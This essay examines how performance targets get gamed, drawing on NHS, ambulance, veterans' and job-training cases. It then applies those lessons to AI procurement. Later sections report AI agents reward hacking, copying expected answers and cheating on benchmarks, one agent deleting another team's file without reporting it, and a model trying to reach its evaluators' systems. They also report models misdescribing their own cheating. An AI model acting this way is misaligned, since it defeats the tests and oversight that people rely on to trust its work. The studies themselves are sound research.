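Gaming improves the measure without improving what it stands for. It doesn't always involve a false record, since recording one long visit as two might comply with the counting rules. Holmström models gaming as a second activity, sham work, that raises the measured result but is worth nothing to the employer. If real and sham work are equally burdensome, and the burden of each grows with the square of the effort, the best reward is half of what real work is worth. A stronger reward would produce more real work, but also too much sham work.

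The people who set a target may not want to discover gaming. Goodhart points out that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, so they may do nothing when they notice manipulation. This is a good reason to have someone else check for it. Campbell noted that when teaching contractors whose pay depended on test scores taught children the answers, an outside evaluator exposed it.

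Measurement error can occur without any reward or motive. Campbell distinguishes variable error, which makes a measure unreliable, from constant error, or bias. If inspectors sometimes forget to log a visit and sometimes log one twice, the mistakes will largely cancel out over a year. But if the software always misses visits to farms, collecting more data won't remove the bias. Fixing the software would correct the count, but it wouldn't prevent rushed inspections.

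### Whether the theory depends on selfish staff

Many people become inspectors or claims officers because they want to protect or help others, so modeling them as people who do whatever pays best may seem insulting and wrong. The objection has some merit, because the worst results in the example depend on staff who are indifferent to the public. An agency that assumed all its employees were indifferent might also impose unnecessary checks.

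Rewards can divert effort even when people aren't selfish. The caring inspectors in the table still cut their thoroughness from 5 units to 2 when the reward was 0.75. The theory assumes only that behavior responds to the reward, so developers who train an AI system to maximize a score can run into a similar problem.

The reward doesn't have to be money. Holmström argues that people want their superiors to appreciate them, and that performance indicators matter partly because they show employees what management wants. A federal "goal leader" who must discuss progress with the agency's head every quarter may feel this pressure without any bonus. A conscientious inspector could even decide that the public needs more inspections because the agency publishes the number of inspections. In a lecture that MIT Sloan reported on, Holmström said the employees in the cases of distortion he discussed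 weren't "evil" but felt they had to produce results to keep their jobs.

Economists have also built other motives into their models. *Solving Agency Problems*, a background paper for the 2014 World Development Report, reviews work on people who enjoy a task for its own sake, who want to help others, or who follow social norms. Canton's *Power of Incentives in Public Organizations When Employees Are Intrinsically Motivated* extends the model with several tasks to public employees who want to achieve the socially desirable result, and notes that performance pay might interact with that motivation.

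If the interaction is harmful, a reward could do more damage among dedicated staff than the table suggests. With a reward of 0.75, inspectors who care about the public produce a public value of 4. If the reward made them feel that only the count mattered, and they cared a little over half as much as before, they would cut thoroughness to 1 and public value would fall to 3.

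## What happened when targets carried rewards and penalties

If rewards divert effort as the theory predicts, the damage should be easy to find in the English National Health Service (NHS) of the early 2000s. The NHS provides free care funded by taxes. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave its organizations, called trusts, a yearly rating of zero to three stars, mainly for meeting a few key targets. Trusts with three stars won more freedom from central control, while trusts with none faced public shaming. In the first year the health secretary called the 12 hospitals without a star the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Nurses at one zero-star hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

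Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland took control of their own health services in 1999. They kept the same basic system as England and set some of the same targets, but they didn't rank trusts publicly or threaten managers' jobs. So researchers could compare similar services with and without strong penalties, which wasn't possible in the American studies of goal clarity.

### What governing by targets assumes

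Gwyn Bevan, a management scholar, helped develop the star ratings while working for the NHS inspectorate and later studied their effects. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood compared the regime to Soviet production targets, called it "targets and terror", and argued that it rested on two assumptions.

One assumption behind such targets is that a part of performance can stand for the whole. A hospital can measure some of its important work well, some of it roughly, and some not at all. Inspectors can use rough measures, such as a hospital's crude death rate, to decide where to look but not to predict what they will find. A government that rewards results on the good measures, or on the good and rough ones together, has to assume that everything else matters little or will be done well enough without rewards.

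The other assumption is that gaming stays rare. Bevan and Hood divide the people who run services into four types:

- "saints", who report their own failures
- "honest triers", who don't volunteer their failures but don't hide them either
- "reactive gamers", who share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity
- "rational maniacs", who don't share the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing

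A target regime can work if most people belong to the first two types and stay there. But an honest trier who gets no stars while a nearby gamer gets three may decide that honesty isn't worth it. The regime can also work despite gaming if its good measures cover nearly everything that matters.

A minister who hears that a hospital has met its target can't tell which of four things has happened. The hospital may be doing well in every respect. It may have met the target by neglecting work that nobody measures, or by doing something that fits the target's wording but defeats its purpose. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact. To find out, somebody has to investigate beyond the reported figure. Bevan and Hood found that nobody did this systematically, a gap they called the "audit hole", and they suspected that ministers preferred not to look. Much of the data came from the trusts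 that the government was rating.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

NHS patients who need a non-emergency operation see a specialist and then wait for a hospital to admit them. In 2000 the English government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for admission, and that this limit would fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland kept a limit of 12 months until 2003, but did not publish hospitals' results or punish managers for missing it.

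Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the English regime:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

As an invented example, suppose the share of patients waiting more than six months fell from 30 to 26 percent in England and rose from 20 to 22 percent in Scotland. The estimated effect of the policy would be −4 − 2 = −6 percentage points. The lowest of the real estimates for six-month waits was also about 6 points. The method assumes that waits in the two countries would have followed the same trend without the policy, as they did before 1999.

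| Patients waiting more than | Fall in England relative to Scotland | As a share of the 1997 level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 6 percentage points | About 20% |
| 9 months | About 4 points | About 35% |
| 12 months | 2 to 3 points | About 60% |

Both governments were also spending more on health. The estimates shrank when Propper and colleagues controlled for spending, staffing or the population's health, but England's advantage remained. The researchers could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the penalties because England introduced both together.

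The Scottish data also show that officials can produce flattering numbers without "terror". Scotland's published figures left out patients with certain codes, including those who had turned down an appointment and those whose cases doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 percent of everyone waiting. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, but with the excluded patients added back, Scotland had not met its limit.

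Shorter waits could still have come at the expense of other care. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked for such damage in the period from 1997 to 2004. In England, relative to Scotland, the average wait fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days, while the shortest waits rose by about a day. Hospitals reduced waits partly by increasing non-emergency admissions by 11 percent. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays didn't change noticeably.

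Death rates didn't rise either. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of around 1.7 percent, and deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 points. When Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another, those under more pressure from the targets had neither more deaths nor fewer. The targets therefore don't seem to have raised death rates, and something else probably lowered them.

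The same comparison between hospitals did reveal some manipulation. Propper and colleagues measured pressure by the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless it treated them within three months. Hospitals could suspend a patient who wasn't ready for treatment, which stopped the clock, or remove the patient from the list altogether. Compared with a hospital near the bottom of the range for pressure, one near the top had these extra cases every three months:

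- 400 more admissions
- 180 more removals from the list
- 70 more suspensions

Some removals must have been legitimate, because people on an old list may have died or found treatment elsewhere. Propper and colleagues concluded that the practice was either good management or too small in scale to affect patients' health overall. But the death rates they used cover only patients treated in hospital. They leave out anyone who was removed from the list and never had the operation, so the study can't show that removals were harmless.

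Auditors found clearer abuses. According to Bevan and Hood, the National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

The worst documented harm came from diverted effort, not false records. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of diversion, and a national study of deaths in hospital would not have detected it.

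A later study suggests that shorter waits may have harmed the quality of treatment. *Performance Management Strategy* (Elkomy and Cookson, 2018) examined 161 English trusts between 2010 and 2014. Trusts with shorter average waits had more patients who returned as emergencies within 28 days of leaving hospital. Elkomy and Cookson think this happened because hospitals sent people home too early to free beds. However, patients at trusts with shorter waits also reported greater improvements in their health after hip replacements. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the research institute that Cookson went on to lead, suggests that hospitals can shorten waits by becoming more efficient or by discharging patients early. Trusts may have differed in which they did.

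This evidence is weaker than the comparison with Scotland. Every trust in the study faced the waiting-time targets, so the study can show what was associated with short waits but not what the targets caused. The readmission data also cover only two years. Together, the studies suggest that the targets cut long waits substantially, with some manipulation and occasional serious harm, but no general decline in hospital care that anyone has measured.

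### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

All four UK countries gave ambulances the same target of reaching 75 percent of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. England was the only country to make the target part of a public rating and the only one to meet it. Ambulances reached fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time in Wales and Scotland, and 51 percent in Northern Ireland in 2005–06. When the Welsh service kept missing the target, the government lowered it to 65 and then 60 percent. The service still missed it, even though it spent more per person than rural services in England.

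English ambulance trusts improved most where the ratings put the most pressure on them. The table, based on Bevan and Hamblin's figures, shows how many of England's 31 or 32 trusts met each standard. The time limit in the second and third rows was 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 minutes in rural ones.

| Standard | Role in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 17 | 26 |
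| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target for most of the period | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table fits the theory of diverted effort well, although a fall in the third row need not be a bad thing. If an ambulance service can't reach both a heart attack and a sprained ankle quickly, it should choose the heart attack. But a category can be a poor guide to need. Urgent calls from family doctors, for example, didn't count as category A, so an ambulance service could give them lower priority however ill the patient was. Staff also alleged that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin doubted that the people who wrote the target would have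 accepted such moves, but the target didn't rule them out.

The response times themselves were not entirely reliable. Inspectors plotted the number of calls by response time for each service. Normally the number declines gradually as times get longer, but in some services it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped just after. To test whether this pattern was due to chance, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls between seven and eight minutes, extended it to the next minute, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. If the trend predicts 100 calls between eight and nine minutes but only 40 were recorded, someone has probably changed the times of the other 60 to under eight minutes.

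The inspectors concluded that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" response times by hand. One other service had peaks at every whole minute, but these were measurement error caused by staff rounding the times. The inspectors estimated that corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6 percent, while results had risen by up to 20 percent since 1999. So ambulances probably did get faster, though by less than some trusts reported.

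The definitions may have been a bigger problem than the corrections. Each trust decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Trusts also disagreed about when to start the clock. The target of 75 percent in eight minutes was precise, but both of these terms were ambiguous, so comparisons between trusts were much less exact than the ratings made them seem. Staff at many trusts claimed that colleagues changed a call's category after seeing how long the ambulance had taken, but inspectors found firm evidence of this only once.

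Officials learned about these problems in 2002 and did little to fix them. In 2006, after whistleblowers came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. The Wiltshire service, one of the worst offenders in the original inspection, had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. By then it had changed its leadership at least twice.

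The government justified the target by estimating that it could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with heart attacks. The estimate came from the period before the target, so it assumed that recorded response times would have the same link to survival once they became a target, which is the assumption Goodhart's law warns against. Bevan and Hamblin wanted ambulance services to also report how often crews restarted a patient's heart. If response times improved and this figure did not, there would be a reason to examine the recorded times.

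### Why managers responded

Managers in England may have acted because they feared for their jobs or because they hated the publicity. An experiment in Wisconsin that Bevan and Hamblin describe helps to separate the two. Researchers ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications in a widely publicized report. Managers at a second group of hospitals received a report in private, and a third group received nothing. The hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve than those in the other two. Managers of low-rated hospitals said they were worried about their reputation. The hospitals weren't responding to lost business, because patients didn't switch hospitals and managers hadn't expected patients to.

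The experiment measured efforts to improve, which don't always succeed. But it supports Bevan and Hamblin's view that a rating changes behavior if it ranks organizations, is published, is easy to understand, and is published again later so that people can see which organizations have improved. These features also make people want to cheat. Bevan and Hamblin accept this and conclude that a government that designs a rating to hurt must design protection against gaming at the same time.

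### The four-hour target in emergency departments

English hospitals also had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. In 2002, 23 percent of patients stayed longer. By the spring of 2004 the figure was 5.3 percent, even though more people were using emergency departments.

Bevan and Hood collected examples of how hospitals had met the four-hour target for emergency departments. Some brought in extra staff or canceled operations during the period when the government was measuring. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside the door so that the clock wouldn't start. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a related target of getting emergency patients into a hospital bed within 12 hours. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they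 had.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reached a very different conclusion after looking for effort diversion and gaming in data from all 155 hospital trusts with emergency departments between 2003 and 2006. They found that waiting times had improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had suggested.

Both accounts can be right. Bevan and Hood's examples prove that some hospitals behaved badly, but not that many did. Kelman and Friedman's data cover every hospital, so they are stronger evidence on whether the target did widespread damage, though averages could hide a few patients being stuck in ambulances.

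More detailed evidence comes from a later period, when hospitals faced fines as well as embarrassment. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the overall target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed longer than four hours, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) examined emergency visits from April 2011 to March 2013 and found a very large spike in the number of patients leaving the department just before four hours.

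Gruber and colleagues had no data from before the target, so they used the spike to estimate how waits would have been distributed without the target. They then compared what happened to patients with what they would have expected at those waiting times. This method works only if hospitals didn't pick unusual patients to hurry through, and Gruber and colleagues found no sign of that in the patient characteristics they could observe.

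They estimated that the target had several effects on the patients it affected:

- Their waits were 19 minutes shorter, a reduction of 8 percent.
- Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more of them to hospital.
- Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent.
- Deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent.

The extra admissions seem to have been a way to stop the clock, because these patients received hardly any additional care on the ward. On that point, Gruber and colleagues' results are less favorable to the target than Kelman and Friedman's. But a patient who survives because a doctor saw her sooner has benefited, regardless of why the doctor hurried.

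Gruber and colleagues concluded that the shorter waits saved lives and that the extra admissions mainly added cost. They tested in two ways whether the admissions themselves might have saved the lives. The target shortened waits more for some levels of illness than for others, and deaths fell most where waits shortened most. The number of extra admissions varied with how crowded the wards were, but the reduction in deaths did not follow that pattern. The 14 percent figure depends on their estimate of what would have happened without the target, so its exact size is uncertain, but a harmful target would be unlikely to produce these patterns.

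The ambulance spike at eight minutes and the hospital spike at four hours look alike on a graph, but they had different causes. Ambulance staff had rewritten some of the recorded times. Hospital doctors did make decisions sooner, though partly by admitting people who could have gone home. An auditor who finds a spike still has to investigate which of these happened.

### Veterans' waiting lists and job-training centers

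The best-known American case ended much worse. The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted its hospitals to see patients within 14 days, and made the result part of managers' performance reviews, which affected their bonuses. Schedulers recorded the wait from the date the veteran wanted to be seen, which they typed in themselves. If the first free appointment was three months away, a scheduler could enter that date as the one the veteran wanted, and the computer would show no wait.

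In 2014 whistleblowers revealed that the hospital in Phoenix had kept veterans off its official waiting list. The department's inspector general found about 1,700 veterans waiting for a primary care appointment who were not on the list. In a sample of 226 veterans, the average wait for a first appointment was 115 days, while the hospital had reported 24. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, resigned that May. A nationwide internal audit then found that 13 percent of schedulers had been told to enter a date other than the one the veteran had asked for. It also concluded that hospitals had too few staff to meet the 14-day target, given the number of veterans seeking care.

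England's hospitals had more honest ways to meet their targets. They received extra money and knew years in advance how the limit would tighten. Propper and colleagues suggest that both helped by giving managers time and resources to reorganize their work instead of looking for a quick fix. They also think staff may have worked harder because almost everyone agreed that waits were too long. Staff at veterans' hospitals presumably cared just as much, but that didn't give them more appointments to offer.

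Job-training centers gamed their measures without falsifying anything. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the federal government funded local centers in the 1980s and 1990s and gave awards to those whose trainees found work. A trainee counted as employed if she had a job on the day the center formally ended her enrollment, and the center could choose that day, up to about three months after her training finished. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that centers chose these dates to earn awards.

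Suppose 10 people finish a course in May, 5 of them have jobs, and the award year ends on June 30. A center that reports all 10 immediately has a success rate of 50 percent. If it reports only the 5 with jobs and keeps the others enrolled until July, its rate for the year is 100 percent, although nobody is better trained. The other 5 will probably count as failures the following year unless they find work first.

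Elkomy and Cookson, citing Courty and Marschke's research, also report that centers engaged in "cream skimming", choosing applicants who would probably find work anyway, and that the gaming made the program less efficient. Cream skimming does more harm than gaming the timing of reports, because it changes who gets help. Surgeons can respond similarly to published death rates. According to Bevan and Hamblin, within a few years of publishing results by hospital and surgeon, New York had the lowest adjusted death rate of any state for heart bypass operations, but economists found that such publication gives doctors a reason to turn down the most difficult patients.

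### The average effect of performance management

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people write about great successes and scandals. The public policy scholar Ed Gerrish tried to correct for this with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies. In *Do Second Generation Performance Systems in Public Organizations Perform Better*, Gerrish (2014) explained that governments had widely adopted performance management without a comprehensive review of its effects. The finished analysis, published in 2016, found that performance management had a "small but positive average impact" on public organizations (Business of Government, 2016). Where organizations also followed recommended management practices, the average effect was two or three times as large. How organizations ran the system seemed to matter more consistently than the policy area, such as health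 or schools.

Performance pay for individual employees seems to work about as well. Another meta-analysis, George and van der Wal's *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?*, found a small positive effect in public organizations, which depended on the country and the outcome researchers measured.

These averages suggest that targets don't always backfire, but don't transform government either. However, a meta-analysis can include only the outcomes that researchers measured. If an organization improves its test scores or waiting times by neglecting something that nobody recorded, the result will still count as a success. The true average benefit may therefore be somewhat smaller than the published one.

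### The conditions under which targets helped

Bevan's research helps explain what distinguished the emergency departments from the Phoenix hospital. According to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, the London School of Economics' summary of his research, targets with penalties can work when they accurately measure key parts of performance and people can't easily manipulate them. If a target is only a proxy for something important, as in policing, gaming may do more harm than the target does good. The history of the audit hole suggests a third condition, that outsiders check the data.

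| Target | Covers most of what matters? | Hard to manipulate? | Did outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care within 4 hours | Largely, since delay can kill | Partly | Partly, through patient surveys and occasional inspections | Shorter waits and fewer deaths, with some needless admissions |
| Admission from English waiting lists | Partly, since follow-up care had no target | Partly, since hospitals could suspend or remove patients | Sometimes | Much shorter waits, some manipulation, serious harm at one eye clinic |
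| Ambulances within 8 minutes | Partly, since survival also depends on treatment | No, since trusts defined the calls and recorded the times | Yes, but with little follow-up | Faster responses, with altered times in about a third of trusts |
| Veterans' appointments within 14 days | Partly | No, since schedulers entered the starting date | Yes, but the department didn't fix the problem | False records and long waits |
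| Jobs for trainees | Little, since it recorded a job on a single day | No, since centers chose the day | Centers could game it within the rules | Well-timed reports and cream skimming |

None of these targets met all three conditions, so the table can't prove that each condition is necessary. Its verdicts are also judgments that others could dispute. For instance, the LSE summary lists ambulance response times among the measures that are hard to manipulate, which is hard to reconcile with what inspectors found. But the targets that came closest to meeting the conditions had the best results, and each failure can be traced to a particular condition that the target didn't fully meet.

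A target can cover most of what matters without measuring everything. The four-hour target did not measure the quality of diagnosis, the comfort of patients and much else. It worked because long waits were themselves dangerous, so a hospital that tried to meet the target usually helped patients. The target for new eye patients lacked that connection, because each new patient took an appointment from someone who already had a diagnosis and might be going blind. A person who sets a target can look for such conflicts beforehand by asking where staff will find the time to meet it.

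Whether people can manipulate a measure depends largely on who defines the terms, who enters the data and who chooses the date. Schedulers in Phoenix controlled the starting date, and job training centers controlled the final one. Taking that choice away would have removed the easiest way to manipulate either measure. The training program, for example, could have checked every trainee's employment a fixed number of days after the course. Centers could still have picked the most employable applicants, so the program would also have needed to adjust for how hard each person was to place.

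Outside checks help only if someone acts on them. GAO warned in December 2012, more than a year before the scandal, that the veterans' waiting times were unreliable. Wiltshire's ambulance service kept altering times for years after inspectors caught it. In both cases, the true figures would also have made the officials who received the warning look worse. Bevan and Hood therefore support Robert Behn's idea of a separate office responsible for performance data, and would give it the authority to ask awkward questions.

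Bevan and Hood also recommend making checks harder to predict. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed triggers them. A health inspectorate could publish its standards and its method for choosing what to examine, but keep the date and the exact sample secret until afterwards. They would add in-person visits, because staff who dislike what their hospital is doing sometimes tell an inspector things that no database contains. They expect these measures to reduce gaming but not end it.

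## Whether these lessons apply to vendors and AI systems

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from public employees such as inspectors, doctors, ambulance crews and their managers. A government that buys an AI system deals with a company and a piece of software instead. The earlier lessons apply to that purchase only if three premises hold:

1. Vendors whose pay depends on a measure respond to it much as agencies did.
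2. AI systems that developers optimize for a measure exploit the gaps in it.
3. Software doesn't differ from officials in ways that make the lessons irrelevant.

### Vendors that governments pay by results

The best evidence on vendors comes from welfare-to-work programs, in which governments pay companies and charities to help people on benefits find jobs. Some providers favor the clients who are easiest to place, as American job-training centers did, which is called "creaming". They also give little help to clients who are harder to place, which is called "parking".

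Britain's Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017, let contractors largely decide how to help unemployed people. The government usually referred people after 9 to 12 months of unemployment, and each main contractor's pay depended largely on its success, according to the National Audit Office's *The work programme* (2014). The government wanted better support for people who were harder to help, but it also expected to pay less per person than it had under earlier programs.

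The program's designers expected gaming. According to the Institute for Employment Studies' *The Work Programme*, a contractor earned a job payment only after a client had worked for 13 to 26 weeks, and could earn more if the client stayed in work. That rule kept contractors from choosing the day on which a job counted, as the American centers had done. To discourage creaming, the government also sorted clients into nine payment groups by the benefit they had been claiming, and paid more for the harder groups. Even so, Carter and Whitworth, researchers at the University of Sheffield, report that creaming and parking remained common.

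An example with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose a contractor earns £4,000 when a client gets a lasting job, and a training course costs £1,000. For one client, the course raises the chance of a job from 30 to 60 percent, which is worth £1,200 to the contractor (0.3 × £4,000). For another client, who has been ill for years, it raises the chance from 2 to 12 percent, which is worth £400. The contractor will pay for the first client's course but not the second's, unless the payment for the second client exceeds £10,000. Payments depend on the type of benefit a client had been claiming, which is only a proxy for how much help the client needs, so the contractor would earn the same payment for both clients if they had been claiming the same benefit.

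Rees, Whitworth and Carter's *Support for all in the UK Work Programme* blames creaming and parking on intense cost pressure, extremely ambitious targets, payment groups that mixed very different people, and badly set payment levels. According to a passage quoted by openDemocracy, experienced providers told the researchers that both were a rational response to the way the government paid. The same article quotes a finding that contractors had cut their planned spending on harder-to-help groups by an average of 54 percent per person since their original bids. Contractors may have cut spending on easier clients too, so this finding doesn't prove that they moved money from one group to the other. The providers' admission is stronger evidence, although they had an interest in blaming the payment rates.

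Creaming doesn't always do much damage. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream-skimming, parking and other intended and unintended effects of high-powered, performance-based contracts*, studied unemployed and disabled Dutch workers who went to private providers between 2002 and 2005. Contracts gradually moved from paying partly by results to paying entirely by results, which let them compare the two. They found that providers creamed and gamed, but this had little effect on outcomes. Paying entirely by results seemed to put more of the readily employable workers into jobs, but the jobs didn't last longer.

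In Wisconsin, public agencies, nonprofits and companies ran parts of the state's welfare program, Wisconsin Works. In 2004 and 2005, companies served 34 percent of participants and nonprofits 47 percent. The program's incentives included performance bonuses and a "right of first selection" for future contracts, according to *Evaluating TANF Performance Contracting* (Choi, 2008). Heinrich and Choi (2007) described how the state changed the way it designed and managed these contracts. Koning and Heinrich see such revisions partly as a sign of how hard it is to get the incentives right.

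The premise about vendors therefore holds fairly well for companies that provide services. None of these studies covers a software vendor, which builds a product once and sells many copies, and so has no clients to park. It could still perfect the cases that an acceptance test includes and neglect the rest, and a fixed price gives it a reason to interpret a vague requirement in whatever way is cheapest to build. These predictions are based on incentives, and nobody in this literature has tested them.

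### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

An AI system can go wrong without anyone gaming a measure if its developers train it on a poor proxy. The standard example is software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to measure, so the developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs.

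Sicker patients cost more on average, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 18 to 47 percent.

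The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing predicted with actual costs in an acceptance test would not have revealed the problem. The auditors found it because they also had a measure of the patients' illnesses. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84 percent. Like OSHA's count of trenching hazards, cost was precise and easy to collect but weakly linked to the outcome.

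### How training and selection reward cheating

Newer AI systems, called agents, can also game a measure. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These tools sometimes give it access to the files or programs that grade its work. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent earns a good score without doing the intended task.

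This behavior can arise from ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt with an automatic grader, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader scores cheating as highly as real solutions, training reinforces both.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of tasks, solving the task honestly in 95 and passing in another 5 by copying the expected answers. If the developers train the model on every passing attempt, 5 percent of the training examples teach cheating, although only 0.5 percent of the attempts were cheats. On harder tasks, the model might produce 1 honest solution and the same 5 cheats, so five out of six examples would teach cheating. The risk is therefore greatest where honest success is rare, just as the veterans' hospitals that couldn't offer enough appointments had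 the most reason to falsify their waiting times.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper on an openly available model, describes both parts of this process. During training, agents could find answers in grading files that the developers had exposed too early, or in public copies of the source data. Filtering by pass rate could then select these attempts as good examples. After adding safeguards, the developers audited 4,352 attempts and confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task. The paper attributes these cases mainly to defects in the tasks and grading, and concludes that the model wasn't being strategically deceptive. This is encouraging for buyers, because such defects are easier to fix than deception.

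Competition on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, can have a similar effect. If one model solves 70 percent of a benchmark and another solves 60 percent and cheats on another 15, a buyer who looks only at scores will choose the second model, which scores 75 percent but solves less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to write a test file but instead fetched the original from a public website, asking for it "verbatim". NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination" and warns that cheating is already a challenge for evaluators.

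### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

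Two other tests found quite different rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) looked for exploits by agents that used tools.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| *BAITBENCH* | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |

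The rates depend on the test as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on one test, while its successor, Opus 4.6, cheated in three-quarters of runs on another, but these figures don't show how much of the gap came from the model. Within *BAITBENCH*, rates ranged from 16 percent on one kind of task to 83 percent on another. Small differences within one test may also mean little. Gray Swan's estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, with a margin that Faisal reports as 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

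Researchers design these tests to tempt agents, so the rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat at ordinary office work. An agency can't estimate cheating by multiplying 62.8 percent by the number of claims it handles. But real targets also have gaps that nobody planted, as the eight-minute ambulance target did. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that agents in an earlier test, EvilGenie, did more reward hacking on ambiguous tasks whose checks were defective. An agency that writes a vague requirement and a weak test would create much the same conditions.

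Telling an agent not to cheat is only a partial remedy. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results didn't reliably reduce cheating. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, agents told not to replace missing software components with fakes still did it, but less often. Some agents broke rules they had just quoted, though the samples were small.

Asking the agent afterwards isn't enough either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines tests in which five models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than the others. The Decoder gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When AISI accidentally made one task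 impossible, the model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from an outside service. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. An agency that relied on such a system's reports of its own conduct would repeat the English government's mistake of trusting hospitals' figures about themselves.

Cheating can also spread. Bevan and Hood feared that gaming would spread among hospital managers, and Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar on about 20,000 AI agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 percent cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent cheated. Agents also faced a new problem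 with no record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

The premise about AI systems is therefore true, but more so of some systems than others. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent on the same scenarios suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem, so it matters which system an agency buys.

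### Repeated testing, repeated errors and new versions

An agency can test software in ways it could not test an official. It can give a system the same case 1,000 times, change one word of the instructions, or erase its memory and start again. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, the agency can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 3/*n*, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 cases. A claims officer would not work through 3,000 invented claims, and would start to notice what the testers were looking for. But the calculation covers only the kinds of case in the test and assumes that the system behaves the same way in use. It also doesn't address how to design tests that a system can't game.

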